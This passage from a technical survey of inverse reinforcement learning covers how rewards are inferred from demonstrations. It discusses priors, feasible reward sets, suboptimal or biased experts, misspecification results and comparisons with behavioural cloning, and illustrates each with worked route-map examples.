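In apprenticeship learning, the choice among rewards that fit depends on the starting policy. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (Junca and Leiva, 2025) describes the result as an arbitrary member of the set of costs that fit. The arbitrary choice does no harm in the original environment.

Maximum entropy adds information about the reward when the expert makes mistakes and the model of those mistakes is right. With 90 trips on R, 5 on M and 5 on G, the fitted weights give the new field's road a total of −11.5 and its grass −8.7, so the vehicle correctly crosses the grass. Moving two trips from G to M, which makes 7 on M and 3 on G, changes the totals to −3.5 and −5.1, and the vehicle takes the road. Maximum entropy can't choose between rewards that differ only by shaping, because all the robot's candidate rewards produce the same probabilities.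 Only the choice of features can. Cao and colleagues suggest that maximum-entropy IRL implicitly chooses one by assuming a constant value function, and therefore a short-sighted expert. That isn't true of Ziebart and colleagues' path model for deterministic environments, in which the probability of an action depends on all the routes that follow it.

An explicit normalisation can also add knowledge if it is correct. GenPQR's anchor made no difference to the choice of route on the original map, but it does in the new field. If the designer correctly sets R's reward to −6, a least-squares fit to the route rewards gives costs of 1.00 for road and 2.96 for grass, and the vehicle crosses the grass. If the designer wrongly sets R's reward to zero, the costs become 0.05 and 1.09, and the vehicle takes the road.

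Belomestny and colleagues say that their normalisation, which takes the reward with the smallest mean square, selects a representative without removing the ambiguity. For the robot, it gives a reward of 1.09 for being at the dock and 1.21 for turning left. This answer is unique, but it uses no information about what the robot likes. If the dock moves to the other side, a noisy agent with this reward turns left 56% of the time, while a robot that likes only the dock would do so 10% of the time.

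A prior adds what the designer already believes, whether or not it is right. Junca and Leiva's prior is a guess at the costs, and their method finds the closest costs that fit the demonstrations. On the first route map, a guess of (1, 1) for road and grass becomes (0.6, 1.2), where R and G tie. A guess of (1, 5) already fits, so it stays the same.

Junca and Leiva tested bad guesses in an inventory problem, where a shop decides how much stock to order and the learner observes an optimal expert. They added errors of up to 100% to the guessed costs, and the distance between the learned and true costs grew with the error, confirming that a bad guess makes the learned costs less accurate. In a grid with obstacles, they used a guess that marked only a random half of the obstacles and goals. It brought the learned costs closer to the true ones but, at low weights, hardly changed the learned policy.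 Evaluating only behaviour in that grid would have missed most of the benefit.

A prior can also describe the structure of a reward without giving its values. Shehab and colleagues study rewards that change over time and assume that a few unknown features account for all the changes. They tested this on a 5 by 5 grid, where an agent's interest in a home cell and a water cell varied. They learned the reward from the agent's exact policy in an open grid, then used it to plan in one grid with added barriers and another with sticky cells. The scores are average log-probabilities of the behaviour of an agent with the true reward, so higher is better.

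| Policy | Barriers | Sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Planned with the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Planned with a reward based on few features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Old policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Planned with a maximum-entropy reward that is constant over time | −1.324 | −1.328 |

With the correct structural assumption, the planner scored close to the best possible. The maximum-entropy method had the true features but assumed a constant reward, and it did worse than an agent that ignored the change of environment. Even a correct assumption may need a lot of data. In another experiment, the reward changed five times, and the learner searched for the explanation with the fewest changes. It found all five changes from 8 million trajectories, but only about one from 200,000.

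### Keeping the whole set of rewards

A learner can also postpone the choice and return the feasible reward set, which contains every reward compatible with the observed behaviour. Metelli and others reframed the problem this way in 2021, requiring the expert's action to be optimal in every state. Lazzati and colleagues relaxed this requirement for learning from a fixed set of recordings. Their set includes every reward under which the expert's policy earns the highest possible return from the starting states, so it doesn't matter what the expert would do in states it never reaches.

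Recordings also don't show where untried actions lead, so the learner knows the dynamics only partly. Lazzati and colleagues therefore estimate two sets of rewards. The inner set contains the rewards that fit under all dynamics consistent with the data, and the outer set contains those that fit under at least one. They prove that these are the tightest bounds the data allow. On the first route map, suppose the learner doesn't know whether G crosses 3 or 4 cells of grass. A cost ratio of at least 2 fits in either case, so it belongs to the inner set. Ratios between 1.5 and 2 fit only if there are 4 cells, so they belong only to the outer set. A designer can use the two sets to check a hand-written reward, which contradicts the expert's behaviour if it lies outside the outer set.

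An agent still needs a way to choose how to act when many rewards fit. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose maximising performance under the worst reward in the feasible set. They also measure how much the ambiguity can reduce performance in a given application, so a designer can judge whether more data would be worthwhile.

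The worst case depends on the measure of performance. In the new field, with only the first demonstration and the costs per cell of road and grass scaled to add up to 1, the 12 cells of road may cost from 0 to 4 in total, and the 3 cells of grass from 2 to 3. An agent that minimises the highest possible cost crosses the grass. An agent that instead minimises its highest possible regret, the extra cost compared with the better route, takes the road, because the road costs at most 2 more than the grass, while the grass may cost 3 more than the road. Keeping the whole set of rewards shows the uncertainty, but the designer must still decide which kind of error to avoid.

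### Learning one reward over many tasks

The second demonstration narrowed the range of ratios more than any of the rules did. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build a method around such demonstrations. They assume that a person's intrinsic reward stays the same across tasks and that each task adds its own known reward. In their example, an autonomous car earns a task reward for parallel parking, while the intrinsic reward covers courtesy to other drivers. A car that pursued only the task reward might park but box in neighbouring cars.

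Two intrinsic rewards that depend only on the state lead to the same optimal policies in every possible task exactly when they differ by a constant. Shaping can't make other pairs equivalent across all tasks, because the dynamics can change from task to task. Rescaling can't either, because the known task rewards fix the scale.

If the agent can design the tasks, it can find the person's intrinsic reward by binary search. For each state, it offers a choice between staying there and moving to a reference state with a reward of zero, and it adds a known task reward for staying. The two rewards for staying add up to at least zero if the person stays and at most zero if the person leaves. The agent then adjusts the task reward and repeats the test. Each demonstration covers all the states at once and halves every state's remaining range. For rewards between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations give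 an accuracy of 0.01, however many states there are.

The vehicle's designer could do the same. After the first two demonstrations, the cost ratio lies between 2 and 4. Choosing 2 cells of grass over 7 of road would show that the ratio is at most 3.5, and choosing 5 cells of road over 2 of grass would show that it is at least 2.5.

Usually the agent can't choose its tasks. Amin and colleagues then count mistakes, which are tasks where the agent's policy falls short of the best one by more than ε. The agent keeps an ellipsoid of candidate rewards and acts on the one at the centre. After a mistake, the person demonstrates the best policy, which rules out the candidates on one side of a plane through the centre. The agent encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid and continues. For d features and suitably scaled rewards, it makes at most

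2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε)

mistakes, even if an adversary picks the tasks. With ε = 0.1, that is 48 mistakes for 2 features and about 1,065 for 10. In the worst case, no algorithm can avoid a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to d log(1/ε).

The bound doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever identify the reward. If the same task keeps coming up, the agent learns nothing new after the first demonstration, but it can repeat that demonstration and make no more mistakes. An unfamiliar task may cause a mistake, which narrows the range of possible rewards. The method is demanding for the person, who must notice every significant mistake and then demonstrate an optimal policy.

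## When the demonstrations are not optimal

Amin and colleagues ask a person to demonstrate the best policy after every significant mistake the learner makes, but people often don't know the best policy or fail to follow it. Drivers take wrong turns, misjudge delays and don't know every road. A learner that assumes their behaviour is optimal may infer preferences they don't have.

### What each approach assumes about the expert

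Ng and Russell posed the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* for "observed, optimal behavior", and their inequalities depend on that assumption. Suppose a driver's true costs are 1 per road cell and 3 per grass cell. The driver always takes route G, straight across the grass, even though route R is cheaper. G is optimal only if grass costs at most twice as much as road. The true costs make grass three times as expensive, so the method rules them out before choosing among the rewards that fit.

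Abbeel and Ng's method doesn't need an optimal expert, because its guarantee is relative to the expert's performance. To do better than a poor expert, the learner needs extra knowledge, such as whether each feature raises or lowers the reward, which Syed and Schapire's game-theoretic method assumes is known.

Maximum-margin planning allows margin violations through its slack variables. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe the result as a reward under which the observed policy has low regret, meaning that no other policy beats it by much. Slack helps when mistakes are exceptions, but if the driver always takes G, costs of 2 for road and 0 for grass satisfy every margin without any slack.

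SCIRL looks for a reward that makes the observed policy nearly optimal, so if the expert consistently makes the same mistake, it learns a reward that favours the mistake. For the driver who always takes G, it learns weights of −0.3 per road cell and +0.1 per grass cell, which reward driving on grass. Klein and colleagues' error bound still holds, because it measures how far the expert falls short of optimal under the learned reward.

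The maximum-entropy model gives every route some probability, so no single trip can rule out the true reward. But it assumes that the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the reward it loses. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that this noise model explains human behaviour better on various data sets, but also that it fails when people err systematically.

### Slips, biases, ignorance and mixed aims

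Four groups of drivers on the route map show how much the kind of mistake matters. The drivers in the first three groups have the true costs of 1 and 3.

- Some slip at random, as in the earlier example with 90, 5 and 5 trips.
- Others are biased: every road cell feels twice as long as it is, so they act, with the same kind of noise, as if road cost 2.
- Some don't know that route R exists. M and G both cost 9, so they take each half the time.
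- In the last group, half the drivers have the true costs and take R, while the other half mind grass no more than road and take G.

The table shows the cost per cell that two methods learn for road and grass. Maximum-margin planning uses a small penalty on the weights, allows no negative costs, and has a loss that counts cells off the demonstrated route. M shares its road cells with R but shares no cells with G.

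| Drivers | Trips on R, M, G (%) | Maximum-margin planning | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | 90, 5, 5 | 0, 1 | 0.96, 2.89 |
| Road feels twice as long | 4.5, 4.5, 91 | 3, 4 | 2, 3 |
| R unknown | 0, 50, 50 | 0.33, 0 | −1, −3 (proportions only) |
| Two different aims | 50, 0, 50 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 (proportions only) |

In the last two rows the maximum-entropy weights grow without limit, and the table gives the proportions they approach.

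With biased drivers, the maximum-entropy model fits perfectly and recovers the distorted costs. More trips would only narrow the estimates around those costs. When the drivers' only errors are random slips, an agent that plans with the fitted costs does better than they do. With biased drivers it does slightly worse, because it always takes G, at a true cost of 9, while the drivers occasionally take R by mistake, which lowers their average true cost to 8.9.

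Ignorance has a stranger effect. A learner that believes the drivers knew about R has to explain why they never took it, and the explanation it finds is the exact opposite of the truth: the drivers enjoy both surfaces, and grass three times as much as road. If the learner instead leaves R out of the comparison, the even split between M and G implies

3a + 2b = 3b, that is, b = 3a,

which is the true ratio. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and others showing that errors about which options a person considered can be catastrophic for reward inference.

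When the drivers have different aims, the maximum-entropy model learns a ratio of 2, which is not the ratio of either group. Maximum-margin planning can't satisfy both groups with one route, so it learns nothing. Feature matching handles this case best, because it reproduces the overall mixture of R and G without having to explain it. In the other three cases, it copies the drivers' average use of road and grass, including their mistakes.

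### Can behaviour reveal both a reward and a way of planning?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner trying to infer the bias along with the reward can't separate the two from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and the planner p is a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and blind spots. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

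Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner has complete knowledge of π and of the environment. Even then, every reward is compatible with π, because some planner ignores the reward and always produces π. Acting cautiously doesn't protect the learner either, because for any policy it adopts, there is a compatible reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under the worst reward. Observing the person in more environments can help resolve the ambiguities that remain with a perfect expert, but it may not help here, because a planner can relate rewards to behavior as arbitrarily in a new environment as in an old one.

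Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the pair. Three absurd pairs turn out to be very simple:

- a planner that always follows π, with a reward of zero;
- a planner that takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 otherwise;
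- a planner that takes whatever action has the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

A program for π needs only a few extra lines to become a program for any of these absurd pairs. Conversely, any compatible pair gives a program for π when its planner is applied to its reward. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than π, so the absurd pairs are at most a few lines longer than the simplest compatible pair.

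The same reasoning applies to a reward and its negative. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward it is given and then acts like p. Then (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R) and takes about as much code. A driver who wants to arrive quickly and plans well is therefore hard to distinguish from one who wants to arrive late but plans against that goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair a sensible person would choose is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify human biases in numerical detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures and between people, and a person may change their own judgement after hearing an argument.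 Despite a long search, nobody has found a simple procedure for extracting someone's reward from their behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann label this last part a conjecture. The sensible pair is complex, but that doesn't show that it is more complex than necessary. Human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program for it might contain something like real desires and real biases, in which case the absurd pairs would be slightly longer. If each extra bit halves a program's prior probability, even ten bits for a needless double negation would reduce it about a thousandfold. But the number of bits depends on the programming language, and no one has settled which language is the right one. The proven part of the argument shows that favouring simplicity doesn't guarantee that a learner will find the sensible pair, but it doesn't show that the learner would choose a wrong one.

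People infer each other's preferences and often agree on them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they did not learn from observation. They hope that a few such assumptions would be sufficient with enough data. On the route map, assuming that driving is never a pleasure rules out the negated reward that the learner inferred from the drivers who didn't know R. It doesn't distinguish a driver who overestimates road from one who doesn't mind grass. To distinguish them, a designer might assume that choices made with an accurate map reflect the driver's wishes better than choices made from memory, though the trips alone can't confirm this.

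One approach starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to people's behaviour. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and others, who learned the planner and the reward in separate steps, ran into significant practical difficulties.

### Which errors in the model are tolerable

Any simple model of the expert will be wrong to some extent. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) study how wrong the model can be before the learned reward becomes useless. Suppose the expert turns rewards into policies by a rule g, but the learner assumes a rule f. The learner observes the policy g(R*), where R* is the true reward, and finds a reward R̂ with f(R̂) = g(R*). The error is tolerable if R̂ is always equivalent to R*, which can mean either that the two rewards have the same optimal policies in the given environment or that they rank all policies in the same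 order.

A learner that assumes the expert is optimal tolerates no error in the demonstrations, even if the inferred reward R̂ only needs to have the same optimal policies as the true reward R*. Let f map a reward to the policy that chooses evenly among all optimal actions, and let g map it to the policy the expert actually follows. The learner chooses R̂ so that f(R̂) equals the observed policy g(R*). If R̂ and R* have the same optimal policies, then f(R̂) = f(R*), so g(R*) = f(R*). The learner can therefore succeed for every reward only if the expert is always optimal.

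The Boltzmann-rational model, which Ramachandran and Amir used for Bayesian IRL, tolerates much more. The learner finds a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the expert takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The summary of *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an expert who usually takes the best action but sometimes picks one at random. If the learner must rank all policies correctly, it can be wrong only about the noise level, which affects the size of the learned costs but not their ratio. The same limit applies to the causal-entropy model.

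A learner that finds the right optimal policy on one map may still choose the wrong route on another. For example, a driver might treat grass as 10 times as costly as road, pick a route at random on 15% of trips and otherwise take the best one. This driver would also make 90, 5 and 5 trips on R, M and G, so the learner would again infer costs of 0.96 and 2.89. R is still the best route under these costs, as the theorem guarantees. But in the new field from the last section, the vehicle would cross the 3 cells of grass, while the driver would follow the 12 cells of road.

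Errors in the discount factor or the dynamics are worse, and none of the standard models tolerates them. Suppose the robot with the corridor and the charging dock earns 1 for every move that ends at the dock and has a discount factor of 0.9, but the learner assumes 0.89. Under the assumed discount factor, adding 890 to every move that ends at the dock and subtracting 1,000 from every move that starts there is harmless potential shaping. Under the correct one, the penalty one step later is worth 900 instead of 890. Each visit to the dock then loses 10, which outweighs the reward of 1, so an agent that plans with this reward and the correct discount factor heads for the corridor.

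*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) replaces the yes-or-no test with a distance between rewards, from 0 for rewards that rank policies identically to 1 for opposite rewards. In their later article, Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the learner can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which the rewards are nearly unrelated. This holds whenever actions affect what happens next. An equally small error in the dynamics has the same effect.

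These are worst-case results, and the example needed rewards a thousand times larger than the true one. For the robot that turns left 90% of the time, assuming 0.89 instead of 0.9 changes the dock's estimated reward from 2.44 to 2.47 if the designer knows that the reward depends only on the state. Skalse and Abate find that prior knowledge about the reward, or about which rewards the learner tends to choose, mostly doesn't change their conclusions, although it clearly does for this robot.

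Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the learned reward. Skalse and Abate prove that if a model is continuous, no limit on such errors, however strict, guarantees a distance below 1. For example, if 100 trips split 34, 33 and 33 between R, M and G, the maximum-entropy model infers costs of 0.01 for road and 0.03 for grass. If they split 32, 34 and 34, it infers −0.02 and −0.06, which reverses the ranking of all policies. The proof relies on rewards close to zero, for which behaviour is almost random, and Skalse and Abate accept that real experts are unlikely to have such rewards.

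Hyperbolic discounting is a more realistic problem. Suppose a person values a reward t days away at 1/(1 + t) of its size. Offered 5 today or 8 tomorrow, the person takes the 5, because the 8 is worth only 4. If both rewards are ten days further off, they are worth 0.45 and 0.67, and the person prefers the 8. No exponential discount factor produces this reversal. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows that the behaviour of such agents generally isn't enough to identify the correct optimal policy, even in some cases where the bias is modelled more accurately.

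In an empirical study by Chan and others, which Skalse and Abate cite, wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the models improved.

### Learning from ranked demonstrations

Other methods do not require demonstrations to be globally optimal. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) requires only that a demonstration be locally optimal, meaning better than small variations of itself. A driver who crosses the grass in a straight line meets this requirement even if taking the road would have been better.

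Bad demonstrations can also be useful if the learner knows they are bad. On the route map, knowing that M and G are equally bad would fix the cost ratio at 3, which no number of trips on R can do. Castro, Li and Zhang prove a related point in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (2019, written in 2011). In their example, an expert chooses between one good option and two worse ones, one far worse than the other. A reward of 1 for the good option and 0 for the others explains the expert's choices perfectly but doesn't show how bad the worst option is.

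Castro and colleagues sort the demonstrators into ranks and look for reward weights under which every rank outscores the one below it. A quadratic program maximises the sum of the margins between neighbouring ranks, with slack for demonstrators who don't fit. They tested the method on a 16 by 16 grid where even rows were better than odd rows but the optimal policy did not show this preference. With four ranks of demonstrators, the learned reward favoured even rows, and its policies scored at least 20% better than those from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. That gap is surprising because the expert was optimal and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm should come close to matching it. The algorithm may not have converged. Castro added a preface in 2019 saying that the paper needed more work before he would submit it for review.

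Later ranking methods, such as T-REX by Brown and others, fit a reward to pairwise comparisons between demonstrations and try to extrapolate beyond the best of them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) points out that, in theory, these methods are guaranteed to improve on the demonstrators but not to recover the rewards that make the best policy optimal. It also notes that they need some demonstrators to be better than others, so they don't apply to a team of equally skilled people with different specialities.

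### A feasible set from imperfect demonstrators

Kim and colleagues return to the feasible reward set and relax its central condition. Each demonstrator k comes with a declared bound εₖ on how far it may fall short of optimal. Let dₖ be the demonstrator's occupancy measure, scaled to add up to 1. A reward r stays in the set if

(best achievable return under r) − r · dₖ ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k.

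Rewards must be nonnegative and add up to 1 over all states and actions, since otherwise shrinking the reward would satisfy any positive bound. As in maximum-margin planning, an extra value for each state turns the condition into linear inequalities. The method doesn't need a model of how mistakes arise, but it assumes that the bounds don't exclude the rewards the learner is looking for.

The route map shows what a bound contributes. Scaling the costs per cell so that road and grass add up to 1 makes the true costs 0.25 for road and 0.75 for grass. On this scale, the 100 trips with ten random slips cost 0.075 more on average than R.

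| Declared bound | Ratios of grass to road cost that fit |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.86 to 6 |
| 0.075 (exact) | 1.94 to 3 |
| 0.05 | 1.96 to 2.5 |
| 0 | none |

Demonstrations from a perfect expert would be consistent with every ratio of 2 or more. The imperfect expert's demonstrations set an upper limit, because if grass had a very high cost, the ten detours would exceed the bound. But a designer who slightly overestimates the driver and sets the bound at 0.05 will exclude the true ratio without any warning.

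Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set, and Kim and colleagues prove that it does shrink if

ε′ < α / n,

where ε′ is the new bound, α is the share of time the newcomer spends on state-action pairs that nobody had visited before, and n is the number of pairs already visited. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is strict. With 100 visited pairs and half of the newcomer's time on new ones, the bound has to be below 0.005.

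Two further theorems limit how far the truly optimal policy can fall short under any reward left in the set. One applies when some mixture of the demonstrators, with average bound ε, has an occupancy measure d close to the optimal one, d*. The shortfall is then at most

ε + ‖d − d*‖₁,

where the last term adds up the absolute differences. The mixture is within ε of the best return, and since no reward exceeds 1, moving from d to d* can't lose more than the second term.

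The other theorem can apply even when no demonstrator, or mixture of demonstrators, is near the optimum. It requires that for every seriously wrong reward, there is some demonstrator that is close to its bound under a correct reward and would exceed that bound under the wrong one. Many poor demonstrators can together meet this condition if their strengths cover the task.

Kim and colleagues tested both situations on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that move the agent elsewhere. Demonstrators who didn't know about a portal planned as if it weren't there. In the first test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the second, each demonstrator knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. All had a declared bound of 0.1. The method picked the reward in the feasible set that most separated the demonstrators from a deliberately poor baseline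 policy. The scores measure how far the optimal policy falls short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps, so lower is better.

| Demonstrators | Feasible set, 1 → 20 demonstrators | Maximum entropy, 1 → 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows more than the last | 0.428 → 0.002 | 0.594 → 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | 0.389 → 0.043 | 0.564 → 0.550 |

The maximum-entropy model hardly improves in the second test, because it assigns high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often, and most of them ignore most portals. A weakness of the measure is that a constant reward would score a perfect 0, since every policy is optimal under it. The comparison with a poor baseline steers the feasible-set method away from such rewards, but the scores don't measure how well an agent trained on the learned reward would perform.

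A second experiment used a measure on which a constant reward would score only 50%. Five demonstrators solved arithmetic problems by calling tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking powers. Each could use one tool correctly and made dummy calls to the rest. Kim and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score responses, and counted how often it scored the optimal response higher than a response with at most one error. The feasible-set method rose from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with all five, while maximum entropy averaged 32%.

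In both experiments the demonstrators have limited knowledge, and combining demonstrators makes most sense for this kind of imperfection. Demonstrators with different aims would break the method's assumption that a single reward lies behind all the data. For example, if the drivers who take R and those who take G both have a bound of zero, the only ratio that remains is exactly 2, which neither group holds.

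The bounds are also hard to obtain in practice. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous bounds and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data. A declared bound is a claim about how well the demonstrator plans, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that it can't be inferred from the demonstrations alone.

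## Whether a learned reward beats copying actions

An agent that has learned a reward can't act on it until it has solved the forward problem, which takes a model of the dynamics or a lot of practice. Behavioural cloning needs neither, because it gets the policy directly by training a classifier or a regression on the recorded states and actions. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) present the sceptic's case against using a learned reward to fine-tune large AI models. They point out that passing data through a reward model can only lose information, and that practising against the reward model can't create any.

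On the route map, cloning does as well as any other method. If the expert takes R on 90 trips and M and G on 5 each, a clone that always picks the most common action takes R. The maximum-entropy planner also takes R, but it has to estimate weights first. Cloning did badly in the gridworld, laser-map and highway experiments, but there it was compared with methods that could plan ahead, which the clones could not do.

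### How copying errors compound

A policy cloned from an expert's actions has data only for states the expert visited. An expert driver who never leaves the road gives no examples of how to return to it, so a clone that drifts onto the grass is more likely to take a wrong action, which may move it further from the road.

Suppose a task pays 1 point for every step on the expert's path. A clone has a 1% chance of leaving the path at each step and never returns. It loses 2.0 points on average over 20 steps and 7.2 over 40. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss, because the clone has twice as many chances to leave the path and loses about twice as many points when it does. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, gives this quadratic growth as the basic error bound for cloning.

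The best-known remedy is DAgger, an algorithm by Ross and others. The learner acts during training, and the expert labels the states it reaches with the right action, so the data show how to recover from mistakes. If a single mistake loses at most 1 point, a learner with the same 1% error rate loses at most 0.2 points on average over 20 steps and 0.4 over 40. But the expert has to be available throughout training.

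Inverse reinforcement learning avoids the problem differently, by using a planner. The planner can compute a route back to the road without a demonstration of one, as long as the learned reward makes returning worthwhile.

### Why theory seemed to favour classification

In 2013, Piot and colleagues asked whether estimating a reward is worth the trouble, and began by comparing error bounds. Let ε_c again be the share of states in which the classifier disagrees with the expert, and ‖r‖ the largest absolute reward. If the training states come from the expert's long-run distribution, the clone's average value falls short of the expert's by at most

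2‖r‖ε_c / (1 − γ)².

The bound comes from comparing the expert's action with the classifier's at each step along the expert's path, assuming that the classifier takes over afterwards. The two actions differ in a fraction ε_c of the states, where their values differ by at most 2‖r‖/(1 − γ). Summing the discounted differences over all steps gives the second factor of 1/(1 − γ). Since 1/(1 − γ) corresponds to the task's length, the bound again grows quadratically with that length.

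Klein and colleagues' bound for SCIRL has almost the same classification term as the bound for cloning, but it adds the error ε_Q in the feature expectations and multiplies both by the concentration coefficient C. For the charging robot whose moves go wrong 1% of the time, C was about 89, so even with perfect feature expectations, SCIRL's bound is about 80 times the bound for cloning. Piot and colleagues concluded that, in theory, estimating a reward only adds errors.

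However, the bound for cloning limits the clone's loss under the expert's true reward, whatever that is, while SCIRL's limits only the expert's shortfall under the learned reward. This makes the theoretical case for cloning stronger. But SCIRL's classifier uses features that describe the consequences of each action, so its ε_c may be much smaller. Both bounds are also loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, no two policies can differ in value by more than 200, and the bound for cloning drops below 200 only when the classifier errs in fewer than 1% of states.

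### A test on 100 random MDPs

Piot and colleagues then ran an experiment on 100 random MDPs, each with 50 to 100 states, 5 to 10 actions per state and 2 to 5 possible next states per action. In each run, the learner saw one trajectory of an optimal expert, between 50 and 500 steps long. They drew 100 trajectories for each length and each MDP, so each point on their graphs averages 10,000 runs. The score was the share of the expert's value that the learner lost, averaged over all starting states.

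The experiment used three kinds of true reward to compare a large-margin classifier with SCIRL and relative-entropy IRL, which also received 50 short random trajectories. An exact solver, given the full dynamics, turned the two learned rewards into policies.

| True reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Dense: a random reward for every state and action | The classifier does better as the data grow |
| Sparse: a reward for at most 2% of state-action pairs | The IRL methods do better and the classifier slightly worse than with dense rewards |
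| State-only: a random reward for every state, whatever the action | The IRL methods do better still, and the classifier worse |

When every action has its own reward, a wrong choice loses little reward, because similar rewards are available from the next state. The best action then depends mostly on its immediate reward, and a learner that tries to recover such a reward must estimate hundreds of unrelated numbers. When rewards are sparse or depend only on the state, actions matter mainly because of where they lead. One wrong turn can put a policy that copies actions on a path with no reward, and the reward has a simpler structure. Piot and colleagues offer this as an interpretation and have no theorem to support it.

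As in the highway experiment, the scoring also favors the IRL methods, because it counts starting points that the demonstration missed, where the classifier's actions are only guesses. Even so, the classifier outperformed them when rewards were dense.

### Changing the dynamics

In the second half of the experiment, Piot and colleagues changed the dynamics after the demonstrations. For each MDP they drew 50 new sets of transition probabilities, without changing which states each action could reach. For reference, they also scored an exact copy of the expert's old policy, which is the best that cloning could achieve with unlimited data.

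With dense rewards, the old policy remained nearly optimal and cloning was still the better choice. With sparse rewards, the old policy lost much of its value, and both IRL methods did better than an exact copy of it when given enough data. They needed shorter demonstrations to do so when rewards depended only on the state. This advantage does not depend on how well the clone fits its data. A vehicle that has learned to keep to the road likewise has the wrong behavior for a field where the expert would cross the grass.

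These are average results for mild random changes, so they don't contradict Skalse and Abate's worst-case theorems. More recent work treats transfer as the main reason to learn a reward, but with conditions. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) criticises methods that pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and plan with it in the new environment, and proposes choosing behaviour that does well on average over the set. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a reward learned under one set of dynamics transfers to another only if the two reveal enough of the same information. Its algorithms therefore choose the dynamics under which the expert gives the next demonstration.

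The experiment's main limitation is that its solver was given the exact old and new dynamics, in problems small enough to store as a table. A user who has only recorded data is in a much weaker position.

### Reward-regularised classification

Piot and colleagues tested that position in 2014 with RCAL (reward-regularised classification for apprenticeship learning), which adds a penalty on the implied reward to a large-margin classifier. The penalty on a recorded transition is zero when the action's score equals γ times the highest score in the next state. The transitions need not come from the expert, and the penalty gives the learner some of the benefit of planning without running a planner. Suppose a random trajectory shows an action leading from an undemonstrated state s to a state s′, where the expert's action has the highest score, 1. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is zero if the action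 in s scores 0.99. Nothing in a plain classifier's training favours that action, but RCAL does favour it, which takes the agent back to a state the expert demonstrated.

When outcomes are random, the penalty is stricter than a penalty on the reward itself because it takes the absolute value for each sampled next state before averaging. It therefore also penalises actions just because their outcomes vary.

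The first test used the highway simulator, with five expert trajectories and no other data. Piot and colleagues used least-squares policy iteration, a solver that works from recorded transitions, to turn the rewards from SCIRL and relative-entropy IRL into policies. The solver failed to converge on so little data, and both IRL methods did badly. RCAL did better than the same classifier without the penalty. The solver converged after they added 100 random trajectories of 10 steps each. SCIRL and RCAL then performed about equally well, both far ahead of the plain classifier, though RCAL reached its best performance with less expert data. RCAL used 30 small decision trees, compared with SCIRL's 3,645 features.

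The second test used random MDPs with up to 100,000 states, in which each action leads to a cluster of neighbouring states and one state in ten has a reward. RCAL did best again. Its lead over the plain classifier was small with expert data alone and large when the random trajectories were added. The IRL methods did poorly because the solver often failed on the larger problems or the features were unsuitable. Sparse rewards had favoured IRL in the 2013 experiment, so the change of solver seems to have mattered more than the kind of reward. However, both tests had sparse rewards, which RCAL assumes.

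### When cloning is enough

For more than a decade, the main theoretical argument against cloning was that copying errors grow quadratically. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this growth can often be avoided without a reward, a planner or further help from the expert.

They study cloning with the logarithmic loss, which maximises the probability of the expert's recorded actions and is already standard in practice. Let the total reward of a trajectory lie between 0 and R, and let the learner choose from a finite set of policies Π that includes the expert's. If the expert is deterministic, then with probability at least 1 − δ the clone falls short by at most

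8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

after n demonstrated trajectories. The length H of the task does not appear. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, about 1,400 trajectories guarantee a loss of at most 10% of R, whether the task takes 50 steps or 5,000.

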